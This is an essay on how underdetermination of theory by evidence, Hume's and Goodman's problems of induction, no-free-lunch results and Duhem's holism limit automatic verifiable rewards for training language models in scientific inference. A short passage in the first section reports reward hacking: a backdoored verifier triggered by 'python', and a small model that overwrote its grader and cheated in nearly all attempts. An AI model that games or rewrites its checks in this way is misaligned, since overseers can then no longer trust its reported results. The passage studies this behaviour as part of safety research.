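# Underdetermination of theory by evidence and the limits of automatic rewards for scientific inference

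## Automatic rewards and the kinds of inference they score

Evidence underdetermines theory when it does not settle which of several hypotheses to believe. A doctor may have test results that fit two diseases equally well, and a physicist may have two theories that predict the same measurements. Philosophers of science have argued about such cases for more than a century, mostly to find out what scientists may reasonably believe. The problem now also matters for training language models. Developers train them with automatic rewards, which are scores that a program or another model computes without a person judging each answer. This works very well where a program can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as in much of mathematics and programming. In science, however, the available data may be consistent with several hypotheses. Whether an automatic reward can teach a model to choose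 well among them depends on what, besides the evidence, makes one hypothesis better than another, and on whether a program can measure it.

### How a verifiable reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of two answers they prefer, and a second model trained to predict their preferences provides the score. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that second model with a verifier, a procedure for deciding whether an answer earns the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to Tülu 3, a published recipe for the later stages of training a language model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the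 Chinese company DeepSeek, then made the approach popular.

One round of training goes like this. The model receives a problem, say 17 × 24, and writes several answers to it. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. The verifier extracts the final number from each answer, compares it with the reference, 408, and gives a 1 for a match and a 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then has to turn these scores into adjustments, and the usual way to do so is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives each answer an "advantage", a number that measures how much better the answer did than its siblings:

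$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of all the answers in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, which measures their spread. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the first answer and lowers the probability of the other three. If two of the four had been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a right answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group are right.

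Earlier methods trained a separate network, a critic, to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) explains that GRPO saves the memory a critic would need by using the group's own average as the baseline. Two mechanisms usually keep the updates small: a clip limits how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and a penalty discourages drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use both in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*.

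The formula uses only the answers' rewards. If all four answers score 1, or all four score 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) states formally that the RLVR objective is the total probability the model gives to accepted answers, and that the training signal does not depend on how the model spreads that probability among them. This hardly matters for an arithmetic problem, but if two incompatible hypotheses both pass the check, RLVR does not train the model to prefer either one.

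### When the verifier is wrong

Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by what each compares an answer with. Answer checkers match a final answer against a reference. Execution-based checkers run the answer, for instance by testing a program. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge the answer. All three kinds make mistakes. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" because the reference reads "1/2", and a test suite may pass a program that has a bug the tests don't cover. Answer checkers do worse on scientific questions than on mathematical ones. In work by Huang and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, rule-based checkers accepted on average 86 to 93 percent of the right answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58 percent in general science.

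The harm from a verifier's errors depends largely on whether they are random. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. Random errors multiply the learning signal by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, and the model still learns in the right direction if $J$ is above zero. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, which makes $J$ equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5 percent to 72 percent on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 76 percent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30 percent.

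When a verifier's errors follow a pattern, a model can learn the pattern. Egashira and colleagues rigged a verifier for arithmetic tasks to accept wrong answers when the trigger "python" was present. Accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean verifier. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what its designers meant it to measure. It can also happen without a rigged verifier. When Wu and Tang made it possible for a small model, Phi-4-mini, to overwrite the program that graded it, the model came to cheat in 99.9 percent of its attempts and solved 1.2 percent of the problems. Models trained to find logical rules have also discovered shortcuts.

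Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, so a verifier's bias does not average out when a model is trained for scientific inference. A verifier that consistently favors short or familiar hypotheses would pass that preference on to the model, whether or not it leads to the truth.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

To see which inferences a verifier can check, it helps to separate three kinds. The first, deduction, draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. For example, if every shop in the street closes on Sundays and today is Sunday, then the bakery in the street is closed. The second, induction, extends an observed pattern. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a classification of cognitive abilities, gives the example of concluding that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far. That conclusion is probable but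 could be false.

Abduction is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. For example, someone wakes up, sees wet grass and concludes that it rained. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that the neighbour may have watered the lawn or a nearby well may have overflowed, and that in abduction the evidence underdetermines the conclusion by design. *GEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating abduction in language models, says that rival explanations come from background knowledge. A reasoner who knows about weather, sprinklers and wells can explain wet grass in more ways than one who knows only about rain.

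The borders between these kinds of inference are not sharp. Some philosophers hold that all good reasoning from data to theory is abductive. On their view, even our expectation that the sun will rise is abductive, because it rests on what we think explains its rising so far.

The American philosopher Charles S. Peirce gave abduction its name and its best-known form. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If a hypothesis A were true, C would be "a matter of course", so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Dellsén's *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (2024) illustrates the schema with combustion. A burning object goes out in a vacuum. One would expect this if burning is a substance combining with oxygen, as the chemist Antoine Lavoisier held, so there is reason to suspect that Lavoisier was right.

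But the schema works equally well for Lavoisier's opponents, who held that a burning object gives off a substance, phlogiston, into the surrounding air. On their theory, a fire goes out in a vacuum because there is no air to receive the phlogiston. The two theories contradict each other, but both make the fact a matter of course, and Peirce's schema gives no reason to prefer either. Most interpreters conclude that he meant it as an account of how people come up with hypotheses, though his own descriptions of abduction vary. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) find that he describes it in one place as forming a hypothesis and in another as choosing one.

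In 1965, Gilbert Harman addressed the choice among hypotheses under the name "inference to the best explanation". On his account, one may accept a hypothesis when it would explain the evidence better than any competing hypothesis would. This requires a standard for comparing explanations. Harman named simplicity, plausibility, breadth of explanation and freedom from ad hoc additions, which serve only to rescue the hypothesis, but declined to explain these criteria further. Peter Lipton later combined generation and choice in a two-stage account, in which people first generate a short list of plausible candidates and then select the best of them on explanatory grounds. The term "abduction" now usually covers both stages.

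Lipton's division fits RLVR fairly well. The model generates explanations, the verifier selects among them, and over many rounds the model learns to generate what the verifier would select. The verifier must therefore contain the criteria that make one explanation better than another from the start. Its programmer can't leave those criteria vague and trust readers to apply them, as Harman could.

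### Formal proof

Deduction is the easiest kind of inference to verify automatically, and mathematics shows how far such checking can go. Lean is a proof assistant, a language in which people and AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking by applying fixed rules of inference.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line, AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. By that evening, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had logged that all 175,187 files compiled without error, that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independently written kernel had accepted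 the complete proof in under 28 minutes. A day after the release, the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), without anyone having to understand it first.

A later dispute shows how little the check depends on anyone's opinion of the argument. A critic, Nielsen, pointed out that one condition inside the proof, apparently meant to express something geometric, was simply defined as "True", and concluded that the whole proof was empty. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the archive from source, which took 52 hours, and found the trivial condition where Nielsen had said it was. The condition does not invalidate the proof, because if every step obeys the rules, the conclusion follows from the axioms even when some steps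 contribute nothing. The kernel does not assess whether a step is deep, natural or relevant.

The verifier is nearly complete. The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. A translator who writes "natural number" for "integer", or drops a hypothesis, may end up with a different theorem or a vacuous one. For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was small, because the statement was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it. Kernels can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models found several in quick succession in 2026, and that the Lean developers responded with more independent checkers and with checkers that have themselves been proved correct. Still, people need to agree only once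 on what the theorem says and which axioms they allow, and a program can then grade any number of attempted proofs.

Some mathematicians don't think such a check captures what they care about. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration posted by Tao (2026), twenty-five Fields medalists object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The Riemann archive lends their objection some support, since, as Schiller notes, it came with no accompanying paper. More generally, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, finds that verifiable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality. In mathematics, though, a proof that passes the check at least establishes its theorem, even if it is unenlightening, whereas a hypothesis that fits the data can be false.

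### The argument in five steps

That difference is the starting point of an argument against automatic rewards for scientific inference:

1. A reward for scientific inference must rank hypotheses.
2. Evidence alone does not rank them fully.
3. What fills the gap is explanatory virtue, that is, features such as simplicity, scope and plausibility that count in favour of an explanation beyond its fit with the data.
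4. No neutral mechanical score for the virtues exists.
5. So an automatic reward either leaves the choice among hypotheses open or builds in someone's judgement.

Methods like GRPO learn only from differences in score, so it is hard to deny that their rewards must rank hypotheses. But the ranking can be coarse. A reward that only ranked refuted hypotheses below unrefuted ones would still teach a model something, and one might reply that scientists should ask no more of a reward.

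The claim about evidence has more opponents. Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine gave the classic argument for it, which is that a failed prediction does not show which of the assumptions behind it is false. Critics doubt that serious rival theories with equal support are common outside philosophers' examples, and that such ties last. The vacuum experiment did not decide between the oxygen and phlogiston theories, but chemists could turn to other experiments. If most ties are temporary, the reward could be delayed until new evidence breaks them, provided that the evidence comes in time to be useful in training.

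Some philosophers would say that probabilities, rather than the explanatory virtues, fill the gap. Dellsén argues that abductive reasoning is a set of strategies for approximating probabilistic reasoning. On a view of that kind, two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well are distinguished by their prior probability, meaning how probable each was before that evidence came in. This mostly moves the difficulty, since a verifier would then need a source for the priors. An older worry is why anyone should expect the better explanation to be the true one. If there is no good answer, rewarding the virtues would train models in a preference that we have no reason to think leads to truth.

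The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, and especially on the word "neutral". A program can easily count the symbols in a hypothesis or the observations it covers, but people dispute whether any such count should settle a scientific question without someone first deciding that it should. Harman's silence about the criteria is suggestive but proves nothing. Tong and colleagues, who set out to train a model to propose research ideas, found it difficult to score a single idea because of "the lack of an objective and universal criterion". Others are more hopeful. Salimi and colleagues call for reinforcement learning with rewards for the explanatory virtues, and *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) already adds two such scores to the usual reward for a correct answer. One measures how much of the observed evidence an explanation covers, and the other measures whether the reasoning runs from observations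 to explanation. The trained models improved on tasks outside their training. Coverage is at least related to scope, but neither score measures simplicity or plausibility, and the reward for correctness still requires someone to fix the correct answer in advance.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion may not be a serious problem for automatic rewards. Tong and colleagues had no criterion to score against, so they trained a judge model to predict which of two papers had drawn more citations and used its comparisons as the reward. This reward openly relies on the research community's judgement, which they count as a strength. Lean also relies on judgement, in its axioms and in the statements that experts approve. A defender of automatic rewards needs to show that the judgement in a scientific verifier can be as explicit and as widely shared as it is in Lean, and that a model in training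 will learn that judgement rather than a flaw in how the verifier applies it.

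## Induction and the many rules that fit the same data

The claim that evidence alone does not fully rank hypotheses is easiest to examine in induction, where the simplest task is to predict how a pattern will continue, without positing hidden causes. Philosophers have found two problems even in this simple case. David Hume asked what reason we have to expect any pattern to continue. Two centuries later, Nelson Goodman pointed out that the same observations fit many patterns, which continue in different ways.

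### Hume's argument

The bread we have eaten so far has nourished us, and we expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of a book from 1748, asked what reasoning takes us from the past loaves to the next one. He concluded that there is none. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, sets out the argument premise by premise. Slightly shortened, it runs:

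1. Inference from observed to unobserved cases presupposes that nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
2. An argument for this presupposition must rest either on reasoning alone or on experience.
3. Reasoning alone establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and one can deny without contradiction that nature is uniform.
4. Any argument from experience presupposes that nature is uniform, and an argument may not presuppose its own conclusion.
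5. So no argument supports the uniformity of nature.
6. An inference is unjustified if no argument supports what it presupposes.
7. So inference from observed to unobserved cases is unjustified.

To support the third premise, Hume remarks that "it implies no contradiction, that the course of nature may change". We can imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks just like snow, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. This would be astonishing, but not contradictory in the way a round square is.

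The fourth premise answers the most natural reply, that induction has worked well so far. It has, but concluding that it will keep working means extending a past pattern into the future, which is what we wanted a reason for doing. Some philosophers think this circularity is harmless, because the reply uses induction without including its reliability among the premises. They also doubt that anyone could defend so basic a form of reasoning without using it. But people could defend much worse rules in the same way. Under the counterinductive rule, for example, we should expect the opposite of what we have mostly observed. This rule has nearly always failed, so by its own standard we should expect it to succeed from now on. Henderson reports that defenders of the circular argument accept this, and claim only that their argument shows our beliefs about induction are consistent.

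Perhaps we should ask only for a probable conclusion. Suppose we draw balls from an urn, putting each one back, and 90 of the first 100 are white. A rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the probability that the next ball is white as

$$\frac{90 + 1}{100 + 2} \approx 0.89$$

Laplace's rule for predicting future draws from past ones relies on assumptions as well as arithmetic. The draws must be independent, the urn must keep the same proportion of white balls throughout, and every proportion must be equally probable before the first draw. Someone who starts with a different prior probability will reach a different answer, and most philosophers have given up trying to show that pure reasoning favours one prior over the rest. The rule therefore still assumes that nature is uniform, through the prior and the description of the urn.

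Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument and denied that science uses induction at all. On his view, scientists make bold conjectures and try to refute them. If a hypothesis entails a false prediction, it follows deductively that the hypothesis is false. But at any time there are many unrefuted hypotheses, some of which contradict each other, and Popper's deductive method gives no reason to prefer one over another. A reward based on this method would be too coarse to choose among them.

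Hume did not want anyone to stop making inductions. He thought custom leads us to make them, and that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. His argument applies to human scientists as much as to machines, so if it were the only difficulty, a developer could reasonably say that automatic rewards are no worse off than the rest of science.

### Goodman's riddle

Even if we grant that nature is uniform, we still need to know in which respects. Henderson gives the example of someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. Nobody thinks this gives the person a reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one.

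Goodman made the difficulty precise in 1955 with an invented word. Pick some future time *t*. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has observed so far is green. Since all these observations took place before *t*, every observed emerald is also grue. The usual inductive rule moves from "all observed emeralds are green" to "all emeralds are green". The same rule moves from "all observed emeralds are grue" to "all emeralds are grue". These conclusions contradict each other, because an emerald that someone first observes after *t* must be green according to one and blue according to the other. (No emerald has to change colour. The grue hypothesis only implies that the green ones turn up first.)

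This is a new problem because it would remain even if someone solved Hume's. A guarantee that past regularities will continue would not help us predict the colour of the next emerald, since "green" and "grue" both describe past regularities. We can't appeal to past success either, because every correct prediction made before *t* by projecting "green" could also have come from projecting "grue".

Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" because its definition mentions a time, since whether it does depends on the language we start with. Let "bleen" apply to objects that are blue and observed before *t*, or green and not observed before *t*. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if observed before *t*, and bleen otherwise", and would complain that our word mentions a time. Which hypothesis looks simpler also depends on the language. We are surely right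 to prefer "green", but the reason does not come from the observed emeralds. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), a paper on automated inference, describes the choice of respects in which the future will resemble the past as "upstream" of induction, which cannot certify that choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* counts the riddle as a form of underdetermination, but mentions it alongside Descartes' evil demon as a radical doubt that science need not share. That seems fair for the emerald example, since nobody has ever seriously proposed that emeralds are grue. But the same problem is much more ordinary in curve fitting.

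### Three points and many curves

Suppose an experimenter measures a quantity *y* at three values of *x* and gets the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The obvious rule is *y* = *x*². But consider

$$y = x^2 + c\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

where *c* is any number at all. At *x* = 1, 2 and 3 one of the brackets is zero, so the added term vanishes and the curve passes through all three points. At *x* = 4 the brackets multiply to 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so the curve predicts 16 + 6*c*. That is 16 if *c* is 0, 22 if *c* is 1 and 10 if *c* is −1. For any value we like at *x* = 4, some choice of *c* gives a curve that fits the data perfectly and predicts that value.

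If a fourth measurement gives *y* = 16, then *c* must be 0, which eliminates infinitely many curves. But this identifies the true curve only if we already assume that it belongs to this family. We can add *d*(*x*−1)(*x*−2)(*x*−3)(*x*−4) to *x*² and get a new family whose members all fit the four points and predict 25 + 24*d* at *x* = 5. The same construction works for any finite number of points. Measurement error allows even more curves, since they then only need to pass near the points.

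If we reward a model for proposing a curve that fits the first three points, the curves with *c* = 0 and *c* = 1 both earn the full reward, so GRPO does not teach the model to prefer either. A designer could break the tie by giving extra reward to polynomials with fewer terms, but that preference would come from the designer.

### No free lunch

It is hard to say how often a learner will be right when there are infinitely many possible curves, but in a smaller example we can count the possibilities. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no features: whether it is hot, is bright in colour and smells bad. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. Suppose we have tried five of them, and none was tasty. Each of the remaining three could be tasty or not, so 8 labellings of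 these three are consistent with what we have seen.

A sensible learner predicts that the other three will not be tasty either. Its score depends on which of the 8 labellings is the true one:

| Correct predictions out of 3 | Number of labellings |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

The average is 1.5 out of 3, or 50 percent. A contrarian learner, which predicts that the other three will all be tasty, has the same table. So does every other learner, because any set of three predictions is all right for one labelling, all wrong for another and partly right for the other six. Having seen five bowls doesn't change the average.

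This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Wolpert summarized the result as "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". On his reading, this applies even to cross-validation, a standard safeguard that picks the learning method with the fewest errors on held-out data. It has no better formal justification, in his view, than anti-cross-validation, which picks the method with the most errors.

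The result depends on giving the 8 labellings equal weight in the average. This treats the label of each untried bowl as the toss of a fair coin, unconnected with the bowls we have tried. If instead the labelling on which none of the three is tasty has probability 1/2, and the other seven share the remaining half equally, the sensible learner can expect to get about 71 percent right and the contrarian about 29 percent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an earlier analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described the uniform average as the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible. It is unsurprising that all learners do equally well in such a universe. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an overview of the field, concludes that learning is possible only if we exclude such cases.

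Wolpert knew that the real world might not be like this. He argued that the burden is on the users of an algorithm to show that the world suits it, and that otherwise they have no formal justification for using it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden is on Wolpert, because a uniform distribution over possible worlds is an assumption like any other and he gave no good reason to accept it. They seem to be right. We should not infer from the theorems that a learner that follows the data is no better than one that goes against the data.

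A weaker conclusion still holds without any averaging. For every rule that maps data to predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly while another rule does well. If the last three kinds of bowl are tasty, the sensible learner gets everything wrong and the contrarian gets everything right. Every such rule therefore has an inductive bias, meaning it favours some ways of continuing the data over others, and it succeeds when the data continue in the ways it favours. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), expresses this dependence as an inner product, which measures how well the learner's inductive bias matches the rules it is likely to encounter.

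### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved that no computable method, however mild its bias, can learn every pattern that a computer could generate, even with unlimited data. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to construct a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a short version of the proof.

No computable method can succeed at predicting every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. Here a method reads a sequence and, at each step, gives a probability for each possible next digit. It succeeds on the sequence if the probability it gives to the correct next digit approaches 1. For any computable method, we can build a sequence on which it fails. At each step, we run the method on the digits so far and write down the digit to which it gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equal. Since a computer can run the method,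 a computer can also generate this sequence. But the method never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half, so that probability cannot approach 1.

We can construct a sequence that defeats Laplace's rule by always writing the digit it gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are tied. Before any digits, the rule gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, so we write 0. It then gives 0 a probability of 2/3, so we write 1. The counts are level again, so we write 0, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The pattern is simple enough for a child to spot, but Laplace's rule can never detect it because it only counts how often each digit has occurred. We could switch to a method that also looks for alternation, but the same recipe would then produce another sequence that defeats the new method.

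In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed solving this problem by taking a weighted average of the predictions of all computable methods. This average succeeds on every computable sequence, but no computer can calculate it. A refined version loosens the definition of a computable method. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg argues that this version avoids Putnam's proof in one respect but not in another.

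Putnam's argument rules out a verifier that contains one inductive rule fit for every science, even if we restrict the sciences to patterns that a computer could generate. It doesn't show how often a good method will fail. The sequence that defeats a method is built by running that method and doing the opposite of what it predicts, and we have no reason to think that nature produces data that way.

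### Local facts instead of universal rules

According to John Norton's material theory of induction, particular facts about a subject license the inductions we make in it, and no universal rule does. Suppose that the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) record how far a ball has rolled down a smooth ramp after one, two and three seconds, in some unit. A ball on such a ramp accelerates steadily, so the distance it rolls from rest grows with the square of the time. These facts license a prediction of 16 at four seconds. If the same numbers record how many umbrellas a shop sold on its first three days, nothing licenses a prediction of 16 for the fourth.

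The theory also changes Hume's problem. Elliott Sober argued that Hume confused the plausible claim that every induction presupposes something with the claim that every induction presupposes the same thing, the uniformity of nature. The second claim does not follow from the first. Everyone has a mother, but nobody is the mother of everyone. If the presuppositions differ, we can support one with another without arguing in a circle. But we then face a regress, because we know about steady acceleration, for example, from earlier inductions that had their own presuppositions. Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly, while Sober thinks it still leads to scepticism. Samir Okasha suggests that an infinite regress may be less bad than a circle.

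I need not be settled which of them is right for the theory to matter here.

 

For a developer, the theory's main consequence is that a verifier needs facts about its subject. A program that scores hypotheses about rolling balls could include the fact about acceleration, but someone has to know that fact and add it. Norton rejects all general rules of induction, though Henderson doubts whether he can do without them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take a more moderate view that suits machine learning better. They keep general rules but let each rule take local assumptions as input alongside the data.

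### Meta-induction

Gerhard Schurz tries to justify induction without assuming anything about nature. His meta-inductive method tracks how well every available prediction method has done and averages their predictions, giving more weight to the methods that have done better. In the long run, its success rate approaches that of the best available method, whatever the data turn out to be. If a soothsayer really could see the future, its predictions would come to follow the soothsayer's. Inductive methods have the best record so far, so Schurz concludes that it is reasonable to use them.

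Sterkenburg proves a related bound for a method that averages over a pool of prediction methods and shifts weight towards those that predict well. The loss of each prediction is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a fifty-fifty guess has a loss of 1 bit. If the pool contains eight methods with equal starting weights, the average's total loss never exceeds that of the best method by more than log₂ 8 = 3 bits, however long the sequence.

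But this guarantee is relative to the methods in the pool, and Schurz's own theorems cover only finite pools. If every method in the pool is bad, the meta-inductive method will be about as bad as the best of them. The guarantee also doesn't solve Goodman's riddle. A method that projects "green" and one that projects "grue" have identical records until *t*, so if they start with equal weights, they still have equal weights at *t*. To favor "green", someone has to leave the "grue" method out of the pool or give it less weight from the start.

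### What learning theory guarantees

The guarantees of learning theory have the same conditional form. A standard method, empirical risk minimization, takes two inputs: the data and a set of candidate rules that the user has chosen. It picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a bound for a finite set of *N* candidates and *n* cases. On average, the error rate of the chosen rule on new cases exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

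$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 cases, this is about 1.9 percentage points. With a million candidates it is only 2.6. The opposite method, which picks the candidate with the most errors, converges on the worst candidate in the same way. So once we have fixed the candidates, we have a mathematical reason to follow the data.

In the oatmeal example, what we can infer depends on which rules we count as candidates. If all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds of bowl are candidates, five labels don't restrict the other three. But if we know that tastiness depends on at most one feature, there are only eight candidates: always tasty, never tasty, and two for each feature. Any two of these agree on at most four kinds of bowl, so at most one candidate can fit five labels, and it determines the other three.

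The bound compares the chosen rule only with the other candidates, so it is of little use if they are all bad. It also requires that old and new cases come independently from the same source. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that these assumptions need their own justification, and that the search for one leads back to Hume's problem of induction. They add that method and assumptions are harder to separate in deep neural networks. Language models are such networks, and no one gives them an explicit list of candidate rules.

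### Held-out data as a reward

These results bear on an attractive automatic reward, in which a model sees part of a data set and proposes a hypothesis, and a program scores the hypothesis on the cases the model has not seen. This is much better than rewarding fit to the cases it was given, because a model that only lists those cases makes no prediction about the next one. If (4, 16) is the held-out point, the curve with *c* = 0 predicts it exactly and the curve with *c* = 1 misses it by 6.

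Learning theory supports the idea too. Suppose that we have 10,000 cases, train 100 methods on half of them and choose the one that does best on the other half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give another bound, which implies that the expected error of our choice is at most about 2 percentage points above that of the best method. The bound holds however strange the methods are, and even if no one can explain why the winner works, as long as the methods have had no contact with the held-out half. If training repeatedly rewards a model for predicting the same held-out cases, its hypotheses will come to depend on them, and the bound will no longer apply.

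The more serious assumption is that the cases we care about resemble the held-out ones. Suppose we take every emerald observed before *t* and hold out a random half. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both predict the held-out half perfectly. Holding out more emeralds wouldn't separate the two hypotheses, because they disagree only about emeralds that nobody observes before *t*. The fourth point separated the curves because they disagreed there. A held-out reward can distinguish hypotheses only where they make different predictions about the held-out cases.

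The presupposition also enters through the choice of training data sets. A developer would normally reward a model over thousands of data sets to teach it to propose good hypotheses in general. If low-degree polynomials generated most of those data sets, the model will learn to propose low-degree polynomials. It will then have an inductive bias that nobody wrote into the verifier. This bias will help on new problems of the same sort but may lead to wrong hypotheses on others.

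Held-out prediction can still be a good reward. When new cases come from the same source as old ones, as when a laboratory keeps running one assay on samples from one population, the condition behind the bounds holds at least approximately. The sensible learner then has a real advantage over the contrarian, and the deceptive sequences and gerrymandered colours are not a practical concern. The developer needs to be right that the source has not changed, but does not need to solve Hume's problem or score any explanatory virtue.

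When new cases might differ from the training cases, the developer can hold out cases that differ in the ways the new ones are likely to, such as cases from a later year, another hospital or a different family of compounds. This is a much stricter test of a hypothesis than a random split, but someone has to decide which differences are worth testing. The developer could try to automate that decision too, but *The frame problem in quantitative practice* points out that a procedure for choosing procedures is itself a procedure with its own bias.

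## Holism and the failed prediction

Held-out data can separate two curves because each curve makes predictions without further assumptions. Most scientific hypotheses need further assumptions to make predictions. The hypothesis that a compound blocks an enzyme implies nothing about an instrument's reading without the assumptions that the compound dissolved, that the enzyme was active to begin with and that the instrument was working. If the reading is unexpected, the hypothesis may be false, or one of these auxiliary assumptions may be, a problem called holist underdetermination. It matters for any reward based on experiments, because the reward is meant to score the model's hypothesis, but the result also depends on the auxiliary assumptions.

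### Duhem's argument

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the problem its classic statement in the early 1900s. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argues that a physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation. Let $H$ be the hypothesis, $A_1$ to $A_n$ the auxiliary assumptions, and $O$ the observation that they jointly predict. The argument then runs:

1. If $H$ and $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are all true, then $O$.
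2. $O$ is false.
3. So at least one of $H, A_1, \dots, A_n$ is false.

A failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis $H$ and the auxiliary assumptions used to derive the prediction are not all true. With three auxiliary assumptions, there are 16 ways to assign "true" and "false" to the four statements. The failed prediction eliminates only the one in which all four are true, and $H$ is true in seven of the remaining 15. Popper was right that a hypothesis is false if it entails a false prediction, but a hypothesis in physics seldom entails a prediction by itself.

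Duhem's best-known example is a test between two theories of light. Newton and his followers thought that light consists of tiny, fast projectiles, while their opponents thought that it consists of waves in a medium called the ether. Newton explained refraction, the bending of light as it enters water, by forces that the water exerts on the projectiles. On his theory, the refractive index of water, about 1.33, is the speed of light in water divided by its speed in air, so light should travel about a third faster in water. The wave theory inverts the ratio, so light should travel about a quarter slower in water. Léon Foucault compared the speeds with a rotating mirror, which turned the difference into a displacement between two spots of light, and found that light travels slower in water.

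François Arago, who had devised the test, thought the result conclusively refuted the projectile hypothesis. Duhem disagreed because the prediction about speed came from that hypothesis together with assumptions about the forces that act on the projectiles inside water and air. The experiment showed only that at least one of these was false. Duhem was confident that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the trouble.

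Philosophers call an experiment crucial if its result decides conclusively between two theories. Duhem denied that physics has any such experiments. Foucault had compared two whole systems of optics, so a defender of the losing system could repair it by changing an auxiliary assumption. Even if the projectile hypothesis were certainly false, the wave theory might be false too. James Clerk Maxwell had since described light as a periodic electrical disturbance, which is neither a projectile nor a mechanical vibration. In *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, Gillies (1995) considers a weaker definition, on which a crucial experiment only needs to eliminate one of the two theories. This definition avoids the problem of unconsidered alternatives, but defenders of the losing theory can still blame an auxiliary assumption.

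Duhem restricted his argument to physics. A physiologist who cuts the front root of a spinal nerve to find out whether a limb loses movement but keeps feeling can see the result without any theory of optics or heat. But Duhem admitted that physiologists who use thermometers and galvanometers rely on the physics behind them, so this boundary was never very firm. Gillies would draw the boundary by level of theory. In his view, enough observed positions off the ellipse would refute Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, whereas Newton's first law of motion predicts no observation by itself. Refuting Kepler's law this way assumes that astronomers have already agreed on the positions, and Duhem pointed out that they rely on optics and corrections for the atmosphere to calculate them.

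### Quine's extension

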